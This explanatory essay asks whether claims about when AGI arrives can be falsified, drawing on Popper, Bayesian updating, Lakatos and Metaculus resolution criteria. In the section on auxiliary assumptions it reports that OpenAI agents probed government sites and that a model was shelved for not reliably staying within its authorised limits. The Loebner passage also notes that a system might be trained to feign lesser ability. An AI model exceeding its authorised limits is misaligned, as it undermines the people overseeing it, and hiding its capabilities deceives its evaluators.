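# Can AGI timeline claims be falsified, and how should physical limits be weighed against trends?

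## What does an AGI timeline claim assert?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most or all of the work humans can do, at human level or better. A timeline claim states when such AI will arrive, as a date, a range of years, a probability by some date, or the word "never". Company heads, academic researchers and professional forecasters publish such claims. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that these groups' estimates have moved from the middle of the century towards the near term over the past five years.

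People dispute whether any evidence could count against AGI timeline claims. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. For example, reaching 2031 without AGI would refute "AGI will exist by the end of 2030", but almost nothing would refute "AGI could come sooner than people think". To tell whether a timeline claim is falsifiable, readers need to know which event it concerns and what form it takes.

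### Which event the claim concerns

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition. Defining AGI this way ties it to something measurable but leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make up "most".

Academic surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about high-level machine intelligence. One definition is machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Another is machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a far harder standard because machines fail to meet it if people remain better at even one task. Some surveys also ask about the full automation of labour, including manual work, which Sarma and colleagues interpret as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. They report that in a survey fielded in 2023, the median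 answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. A newspaper might call either milestone AGI, but the same group of researchers gave dates for them 69 years apart. Part of that gap comes from how the survey framed its questions.

Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves it out. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records on short-range questions) about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Some questions on Metaculus, a website that pools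 forecasts from its users, do include robotics.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, instead defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system might do most paid office work and still fail that test.

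A further group of forecasts concerns milestones on the way to AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, works with three of them:

- An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI.
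- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

Only the last of these is AGI in the usual sense, and only if the definition excludes physical work. A forecast for the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher is a forecast of AGI only if we assume that such systems would soon build the rest.

A claim about when an ability arrives also differs from a claim about when it is used. An AI may exist inside the company that built it well before other firms adopt it, and those firms may adopt it well before anyone can see an effect on wages or output. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

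### What form the claim takes

The simplest AGI timeline claim gives a date or a short range. In October 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years away, which puts it in 2028 or 2029. He gave no probability, so a listener cannot tell whether he is nearly certain or thinks it a little more likely than not. Such a claim also needs the date the speaker made it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis's estimate moved from five to ten years in December 2025 to around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and to 2028 or 2029 by October. Other outlets give somewhat different intermediate figures.

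A probability that AGI will arrive by a given date is more informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, published on 10 November, gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Someone at the lower end of that range thinks such a system probably won't arrive before 2028.

A full probability distribution gives the chance that AGI arrives in each period and the chance that it never arrives. Many published figures are single numbers taken from such a distribution, usually the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The invented distribution below has a median of 2035.

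| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 15% | 15% |
| 2030–2032 | 20% | 35% |
| 2033–2035 | 15% | 50% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 62% |
| 2041–2060 | 18% | 80% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | |

A forecaster who holds these beliefs gives AGI only a 5% chance of arriving in 2035 itself, if the 15% for 2033–2035 is spread evenly over the three years. The most likely three-year period is 2030–2032, which is earlier than the median because a long tail of late dates makes the median later. The distribution also leaves about one chance in three that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2045. Anyone who calls the forecast wrong because AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035, or right because it arrived during that year, has misread it.

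This confusion arose with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. Many readers took the title for a prediction of the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

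A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments or companies do slow it, the forecast lapses without having been right or wrong. Conditions can also disappear when people repeat a number. In the spring of 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists at 80%. The year 2050, which circulates as the experts' median, is their median if that happens. On the same condition the panel gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the chances without the condition: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since it combines the medians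 of separate questions as if one person had answered them all.)

A conditional forecast is easy to mistake for a causal claim, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises for forecasting in general. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a high probability "if investment keeps doubling". The money might bring AGI about, or investors might keep paying only if AI is already improving quickly, which would make the investment mostly a sign of progress. The forecast can be accurate in both cases, but cutting the investment would delay AGI only in the first.

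The last form is "never". A recent example is *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), in which a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI argues from what he calls the physical reality of computation. The strength of such a claim depends on its exact wording. OODA Loop's short trade-press notice of the essay, published under the same title, summarises it as the view that AGI "may never emerge". Unlike the title, that wording is compatible with a fair chance that AGI does emerge. "Never" also differs from "not this century", and the remaining 20% in the institute's survey covers both.

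### The present spread

Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the second half of the century. Lifland and colleagues think AI that can automate all white-collar work may well arrive before 2028, and Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. The Metaculus median was about 2033 early in the year, on criteria less demanding than most definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for its own condition is 2050 (2047 among the superforecasters). Dettmers says AGI will never arrive.

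The shortest AGI timelines became sharply shorter in November 2026, on evidence that is hard to check. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, placed four researchers inside the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so few outsiders can judge the estimate. The AI Futures Project gave the report as its largest single reason for shortening its timelines. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but kept the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, and warned against treating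 full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

### The two kinds of argument

Most reasons for a timeline claim involve compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second (FLOP/s) performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day. To train a model, a developer feeds it very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs improve. Running the model, called inference, takes further compute every time somebody uses it. Too little compute for training could delay the first AGI, and too little for inference could make an AGI, once built, more expensive than the people it might replace.

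One kind of argument extends a measured trend. METR estimates the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated reliability. In May 2026 the best measured horizon at 80% reliability was about three hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had estimated shortly before that horizons were doubling every four months or so, and Kokotajlo's median guess was that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 650, which takes a little over nine doublings. At four months each, that leads to the middle of 2029. At five and a half months, the figure the group had used until then, it leads to the second half of 2030. (The group's actual model is more elaborate and allows for AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo's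 median in April was mid-2028.)

The arithmetic needs a linking assumption, a claim that some value of the measured quantity amounts to the milestone or brings it about. Here the assumed value is a one-year horizon, which Kokotajlo had just lowered from three years. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

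The other kind of argument starts from a limit on computing. Suppose AI data centres double their electricity use every year, and power companies can supply at most eight times what the centres use today. Headroom is the factor by which a quantity can still grow before it reaches a limit. Here it is eight, so three more years of doubling would use it up. If AGI needs more compute than that power can support, it will not arrive on schedule, however smooth the trend has been. The same reasoning applies to chip production and to the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory. Arguments of this kind also need a linking assumption, in this case about how much compute AGI requires, and better software can reduce that amount.

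The two sides can reach different dates from sound data because their data concern different things. A trend line records growth so far, and growth towards a ceiling looks almost the same as unlimited growth while the ceiling is far away. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows the standard S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 1,000. When unlimited growth would have brought it to 32, it stands at 31, a difference too small for most measurements to detect. Five doublings later, unlimited growth would have brought it to 1,024, but it has reached only about 506. Data on power and chips can help to locate the ceiling, but they don't show whether AGI lies above or below it.

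People who expect fast progress can also accept that limits exist. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* examines feedback loops in which AI improves its own software and hardware. It accepts that gains in software, chip technology and chip production will all eventually level off, and that progress could slow long before they do. This position differs from Dettmers's on how much progress can happen before the limits are reached.

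People who work only from trends also disagree about the data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extended benchmark trends with OpenAI's figures on the tasks its staff give to AI. It finds that the length of task completed at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extended trends implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, which has published less. A few weeks earlier, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) revisited his March 2025 projection of what a continued trend would mean by the end of 2026, and found that progress had been faster than he projected.

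## Can observation refute a claim about when AGI will arrive?

Whether observation can refute a timeline claim depends on the claim's form. The table lists four forms, assuming for now that people would recognise AGI if they saw it.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will exist by the end of 2030 | Reaching 2031 without AGI | AGI arriving by then |
| AGI will come some day | Nothing | AGI arriving at any time |
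| AGI will never come | AGI arriving at any time | Nothing |
| There is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Strictly, nothing | Strictly, nothing |

### Dates, "some day" and "never"

The philosopher Karl Popper held in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. He compared natural laws to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. "AGI will never come" has the same form. One AGI would refute it, but no number of years without AGI would prove it, because AGI might still come later.

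"AGI will come some day" is what Popper calls an existential statement, like "there are white ravens". Nobody can search the whole world, past and future, to show that a thing never exists, so no observation contradicts the statement. Popper therefore classed isolated statements of this kind as non-empirical.

Observation can refute a claim about when AGI will arrive if the claim includes a deadline. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022), a paper in the journal *Philosophies*, uses bread as an example. Observers could refute the claim that bread will stop nourishing people sometime next week, but not the claim that it will stop some day. Similarly, "AGI between 2027 and 2030" covers four years, and each year that ends without AGI rules out one of them until none is left. "AGI some day" covers infinitely many years, so observers can never rule them all out. If someone names a new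 date whenever the old one passes, observation refutes each dated claim but can't refute the underlying claim that AGI will arrive some day.

Some predictions combine a testable claim with one that is hard to test. In 2025 one sceptic predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would still not be imminent. AGI's arrival before that day would refute the prediction. But if AGI has not arrived by then, people could argue indefinitely about whether it is imminent.

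An undated claim can also become testable as part of a larger theory. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. "AGI will come" becomes testable in a similar way if someone adds a theory of how it will come, for instance that a model trained with a stated amount of compute will be able to do most office work. If a developer trained such a model and it could not do the work, the theory would be false, though AGI might still come by another route.

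The same applies to the claim that AGI will never arrive. Engineers dismiss perpetual motion machines mainly because the conservation of energy has survived many other tests; failed attempts to build one are only a small part of the evidence. Physics could also support the claim about AGI, as Dettmers tries to show, but how strongly depends on whether the physical premises are true and whether "never" follows from them.

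### What would refute a probability?

If a forecast gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, neither its arrival nor its absence by then would logically contradict the forecast. Popper met the same difficulty with coins. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in every million sets of 20 tosses, so such a run does not contradict the hypothesis that a coin is fair, even though most people would stop believing it. Popper concluded that probability statements, taken strictly, rule out nothing observable.

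Physicists nevertheless reject probability hypotheses all the time. Popper explained this as a decision about method. They agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out, and when such a result occurs, they call the hypothesis false for practical purposes. He admitted that logic does not determine how improbable a result must be.

The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed an explicit rule of this kind in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971), which Popper welcomed as a most important contribution to the problem. The basic idea, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to choose an event that would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true, and to reject the hypothesis if the event happens. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, the event might be getting fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads in 100 tosses, which a fair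 coin would do with a probability of about 3.5%.

Suppose we reject a forecast whenever something happens to which it gave less than a 5% chance. When the event happens only once, this rule can reject only extreme forecasts. If AGI arrives by the forecast date, we reject forecasts that gave arrival less than 5%, and if it doesn't, we reject those that gave arrival more than 95%. We would not reject a forecast of 30% by the end of 2030 in either case, because it gives 30% to arrival and 70% to non-arrival. Most published forecasts for the next few years lie between 5% and 95%.

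Asking for the year of arrival allows more possible outcomes but creates another problem. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 25 years, at 4% each. Whichever year AGI arrives, an event with a probability below 5% will have happened, so a critic who chooses the unlikely event afterwards can always reject the forecast. Choosing the event beforehand prevents this, but many different events are equally improbable under one hypothesis, and two reasonable choices among them can lead to opposite verdicts on the same data. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* traces this objection to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and the philosopher Michael Redhead.

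The paper's solution is to ask whether a hypothesis is falsifiable before asking when data have falsified it. Roughly, a statistical hypothesis is falsifiable if, for any chosen error rate, there is a test that rejects the hypothesis no more often than that rate if it is true, and becomes practically certain to reject it as the sample grows if it is false. The hypothesis that a coin is fair meets this definition because we can keep tossing the coin, but a probability for the first arrival of AGI does not, because the sample can never grow beyond one.

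Popper thought physicists could ignore an improbable result because they could not reproduce it at will, whereas a reproducible deviation would count against the hypothesis. Applying this reasoning to AGI timelines has the same problem, because nobody can rerun the 2020s to see how often AGI arrives.

On the frequentist view, which most physicists have held, probabilities apply only to large collections of similar cases, so some people conclude that a probability of AGI by 2030 means nothing. Appleby (2004), in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, argues instead for the Bayesian view, on which probabilities apply to single events. The statistician Philip Dawid accepts personal probabilities but wants a link between them and the world. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, points out that we can test what someone believes by watching how they bet. A forecaster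 who gives AGI a 30% chance and refuses good odds on it probably doesn't believe the figure. But the bet reveals only what the forecaster believes, not whether AGI will arrive.

### Weighing forecasters against each other

Bayesians ask how an outcome should change our confidence in one forecast compared with another. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply our initial confidence in each forecast by the probability that forecast gave to what happened, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

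Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2029 at 60%, 15% and 1%, and a reader starts with equal credence in each. If AGI does not arrive by then, the probabilities they gave to that outcome were 40%, 85% and 99%. These add up to 224%, so the reader's credence in the first forecaster falls from a third to 40/224, or about 18%. If AGI does arrive, the probabilities add up to 76%, and that credence rises to 60/76, or about 79%.

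| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2029 | Credence at the start | Credence if AGI does not arrive | Credence if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 18% | 79% |
| 15% | 33% | 38% | 20% |
| 1% | 33% | 44% | 1% |

Neither outcome refutes any of the three forecasters, but either should change how much the reader trusts each of them. Non-arrival favours the 1% forecaster over the 60% forecaster by about 2.5 to 1 (99 to 40), while arrival favours the 60% forecaster by 60 to 1. A forecaster loses more credibility the less likely they thought the outcome was, and non-arrival is the weaker evidence because even the 60% forecaster gave it a 40% chance.

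This asymmetry does not give bold forecasters an unfair advantage. The reader starts by giving AGI a probability of about 25% of arriving by the end of 2029, the average of the three forecasts. So the reader expects about a 75% chance of a modest shift towards the cautious forecasters and about a 25% chance of a large shift towards the bold one. Weighted by those chances, the shifts cancel out exactly. They have to, because a reader who expected to become more confident in one forecaster should already be more confident.

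The absence of AGI refutes short timelines only slowly. A 60% chance over the three years from 2027 to 2029 is roughly a 26% chance each year, if AGI has not already arrived. If the boldest forecaster kept to that annual figure and the most cautious kept to about a third of a percent a year, AGI's absence would not favour the cautious one by about 20 to 1 until the end of 2036. Deciding between them sooner requires evidence about something else they disagree on.

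In October 2025 one sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years, so by about the end of 2032, at significantly less than one in 1,000. This forecast is about as close to a refutable claim as a probability can be. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to it and to a rival forecast of 15% for the same period. AGI's arrival in that period would lower the reader's credence in the sceptic's forecast from 50% to below 1%, while non-arrival would raise it only to 54%. Arrival would also refute the sceptic's forecast under the kind of rule that Gillies proposed, at any of the usual thresholds.

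However, the sceptic reduced the risk in two ways. The first was to define AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do. An AI could do a good deal of paid work without meeting that definition. The second was to put confidence in the estimate at over 95%, which leaves room for doubt about it. When an estimated probability is very small, a little doubt about the argument behind it can matter more than the estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and that the proper figure would then be 10%. The overall chance of AGI would be about 0.6%, six times the headline figure.

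Bayesian comparison only ranks the forecasts under consideration, so the best of them may still be poor. Dawid distinguishes this relative assessment from the absolute question of whether a set of probabilities fits the world, which he answers by comparing the probabilities with observed frequencies. That comparison requires many events. A successful forecast also supports the probability more than the reasoning behind it. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, two forecasters who gave its arrival by then a 1% chance will gain equal credence, even if one had good reasons and the other made a mistake about physics.

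### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as continued investment, a steady supply of chips and the absence of a major war. If AGI does not arrive by the forecast date, the forecaster can blame one of these assumptions and still maintain that the underlying theory of AI progress was right.

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics always tests a group of hypotheses together, including assumptions about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is false. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general. Popper thought that if scientists have set out clearly which conclusions depend on which assumptions, they can sometimes tell which part of a theory a failed prediction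 affects.

Probabilities help to show how far a failed forecast can be blamed on one of its assumptions. Suppose a reader gives a theory of rapid AI progress a 50% chance of being correct, and is 90% sure that nobody will slow AI development down. If both hold, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and otherwise it has a 5% chance. If the date passes without AGI and the reader learns nothing else, credence in the theory should fall from 50% to about 16%, and credence in the assumption from 90% to about 83%. If the reader had been only 50% sure of the assumption, credence in the theory would have fallen to about 36%. A forecaster who wants to blame an assumption afterwards should therefore have expressed doubt about it beforehand.

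Some forecasts apply only if AI progresses "as fast as technically feasible". Usually anyone can see whether governments or companies have slowed AI development, but it can be hard to say how much of a slowdown breaks that condition. Events in August and September 2026 show how easily people could disagree about whether it still holds.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported a broader pause at OpenAI, to last until the company was confident it had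 additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

If the condition is read strictly, any of these pauses broke it, and every forecast that depended on it lapsed in August 2026. Few forecasters would accept that, because no evidence could then count for or against their forecasts. Estimating the delay is more sensible. A two-week pause is little more than 1% of the three years from 2027 to 2029, and even if it delayed all later work by two weeks, it could not explain a forecast that was wrong by several years. An open-ended pause could explain more, depending on how long it lasts and whether competitors carry on.

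The shelved release matters only under some definitions of AGI. OpenAI had already built the model, so withholding it does not affect a forecast about what AI can do inside a laboratory. It could affect a forecast that requires a commercially available system, such as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's.

People may also disagree about whether these delays were a choice. A believer in short timelines may see a company holding back a powerful technology it could have kept developing. A sceptic may answer that an AI that doesn't stay within its instructions can't yet do most jobs, and that making it reliable is part of the technical problem. On the sceptic's account, the pause did not interfere with progress "as fast as technically feasible", because the unsolved reliability problem limited what was feasible.

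Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by saying in advance what would violate their condition, such as the three leading developers all stopping training of their largest models for six months. They can also publish an unconditional forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. A slowdown would not void this forecast, because the forecaster has already allowed for one.

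### Revision and rescue

A forecaster who changes an assumption after a failed prediction may be learning from it or protecting a favourite theory. In the 1970s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell these apart. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory's central ideas (its "hard core") after one failure. Instead, they adjust the surrounding assumptions (its "protective belt"). He called these adjustments progressive if they lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already happened.

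Astronomy provides an example of each result. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match the theory, astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable at first because it gave observers something specific to look for, but it would have been unreasonable to keep relying on it after repeated searches had failed.

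Some revisions of AGI timelines are legitimate because they follow from what the forecaster has already published. The invented distribution in the previous section had a median at the end of 2035 and gave a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If that date passes without AGI, the forecaster has to remove the 15% and rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The median then moves to early 2039, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. A reader could have calculated this new median years in advance, although the revision may look as though the forecaster keeps pushing AGI into the future.

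Other revisions draw on new evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and they regard such changes as a sign that forecasters respond to evidence. His group has since shortened its timelines again. Revising in both directions counts in the group's favour, since someone defending a fixed belief would be unlikely to do so. By Lakatos's standard, though, the group must also derive new predictions from its updates that could fail before AGI arrives, and some of those predictions must come true.

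Changing what a prediction covers is more suspect. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later acknowledged that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but said it was true within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Some readers believe he meant Anthropic's code from the start. Others took him to mean all code, in which case the later version rescues the prediction by narrowing it. Because the original wording allowed both readings, the outcome could not settle whether the prediction was correct.

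Popper asked scientists to state a theory definitely enough that everyone would recognise a new assumption as a change to it. For AGI timelines, this means writing down the assumptions and the evidence that would lead to a revision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if an AI independently completes software projects that take several weeks, or if more than half of AI research is automated. Believers in short timelines could publish similar lists. If they predicted that AI would be doing half of all AI research by a certain date and it wasn't, they would have to explain why before the deadline for AGI itself.

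### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction of AGI, unlike one of an eclipse, can influence the outcome by affecting the people who build AI. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talented staff, which may bring AGI closer, but they may also alarm governments into regulating, which may delay it. Pessimistic forecasts can discourage investment.

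Moore's law is the best-known precedent. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and he predicted that this would continue. Semiconductor companies came to plan around the trend, and they worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". His prediction was correct, but the doublings were regular partly because companies were aiming at a shared target, so they are weak evidence that chips would have improved at the same rate without one.

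An AGI forecast can affect when AGI arrives. Suppose a famous forecast of AGI by 2029 persuades investors to spend far more, and AGI arrives in 2029. The forecaster was right about what would happen and deserves the credence given by Bayes' theorem. But observation can't directly show whether AGI would have arrived by then without the forecast, because nobody can see the world in which the forecast never appeared.

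People's reactions to a forecast can also help make it false. Suppose that AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if no forecast were published, and that every 10 percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough caution to lower that chance by 4 points. Publishing 50% would reduce the chance to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong as soon as people acted on it. A forecaster who anticipated the reaction could publish about 36%, which would leave the chance at about 36%. Nobody knows the size or even the direction of the real effect, but a forecaster can at least say whether the published figure allows for it.

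Warnings are especially hard to judge. Suppose someone predicts dangerous AGI by 2028 unless governments act, and governments do act. If dangerous AGI then doesn't arrive by 2028, the warning could have been either correct or mistaken. To tell which, observers would need evidence of what the policies stopped, such as training runs that developers had planned and then cancelled.

### Is falsifiability the wrong standard?

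Some critics think falsifiability is the wrong test for a forecast. The statistician William Briggs argues that no observation can contradict a probability strictly between 0 and 1. His blog post *A new cure for insomnia* gives the example of a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, which is logically consistent with both rain and dry weather. If a good forecast had to be strictly falsifiable, weather forecasts would fail as surely as AGI forecasts, even though weather forecasts are plainly useful.

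The objection succeeds against strict falsifiability, but AGI forecasts are still harder to test than weather forecasts. Meteorologists issue a new forecast every day and can check whether it rains on about nine in ten of the days to which they gave a 90% chance. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, so forecasts of it can't be checked this way. The Bayesian comparison still requires, as Popper did, that a claim make some observations more likely than others. A claim that fits every outcome equally well gains no support from any of them, however much data its supporters collect. Popper's example in *Science as Falsification* is astrology, which fell short of scientific standards even though astrologers could cite a great mass of horoscopes and biographies.

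A different defence is that people need forecasts for planning, whether or not anyone can test them. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios military planners use. Planners prepare for an attack they think improbable if it would do enough damage, without waiting for agreement on its probability. Similarly, a government could reasonably prepare for a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and reaching 2031 without AGI would not show that preparing was foolish.

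This works well for cheap precautions, which make sense across a wide range of probabilities, but less well for expensive ones. A government deciding whether to spend heavily on the assumption that AGI will arrive within three years has to treat probabilities of 60%, 15% and 1% differently, so it needs some reason to trust one figure more than the others.

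## How would anyone establish that AGI has arrived?

A deadline makes a claim about AGI refutable only if people can agree, after it passes, whether AGI exists. They already disagree. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that AGI had arrived, but two researchers interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* did not. Whether Astra has refuted the forecasts that AGI would not arrive before 2030 depends on whether Brockman is right.

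Forecasters try to prevent such disputes with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The rules need to be clear enough that different people applying them reach the same verdict, and close enough to what people mean by AGI that the verdict matters. These aims conflict because the easiest things to check, such as test scores, are often the furthest from what people mean.

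### Metaculus's two questions

The best-known criteria come from two Metaculus questions. The easier one to satisfy is Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system to meet four conditions that a typical college graduate could meet easily.

The first condition is to reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The test must be of the type used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, describes the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay argues that passing such a test is the hardest of the four conditions because judges can aim their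 questions at any weakness they find. A bot must also hide its strengths, since anyone who instantly gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. A very capable system could therefore fail unless its developer had trained it to act less capable.

Nobody can now win the Loebner Prize silver medal, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The condition for weakly general AI can still be met because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone would have to organise one and persuade others that it was equivalent.

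The next condition is a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Language models trained for this task passed 90% several years ago, so today's best systems very probably meet the condition.

The system must also match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Models' ability to do this is no longer in doubt, since OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems far harder than any school exam. However, the training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Most large models probably don't meet this condition because they are trained on huge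 collections of text, but outsiders can't check because developers don't publish full lists of what is in them.

The last condition is to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*, an early OpenAI system usually found 22 rooms at its best setting and occasionally all 24. But it needed far more than 100 hours of practice, and it couldn't take an SAT. The question requires one "unified" system that could, for instance, also explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Current general models learn unfamiliar puzzle games well, which makes success plausible, but someone would have to run this test.

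The harder Metaculus question asks about the first "general AI system", and its conditions need only be achievable by some humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists them:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
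- On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that an AI system would pass a long, informed and adversarial version of the Turing test in May 2029.

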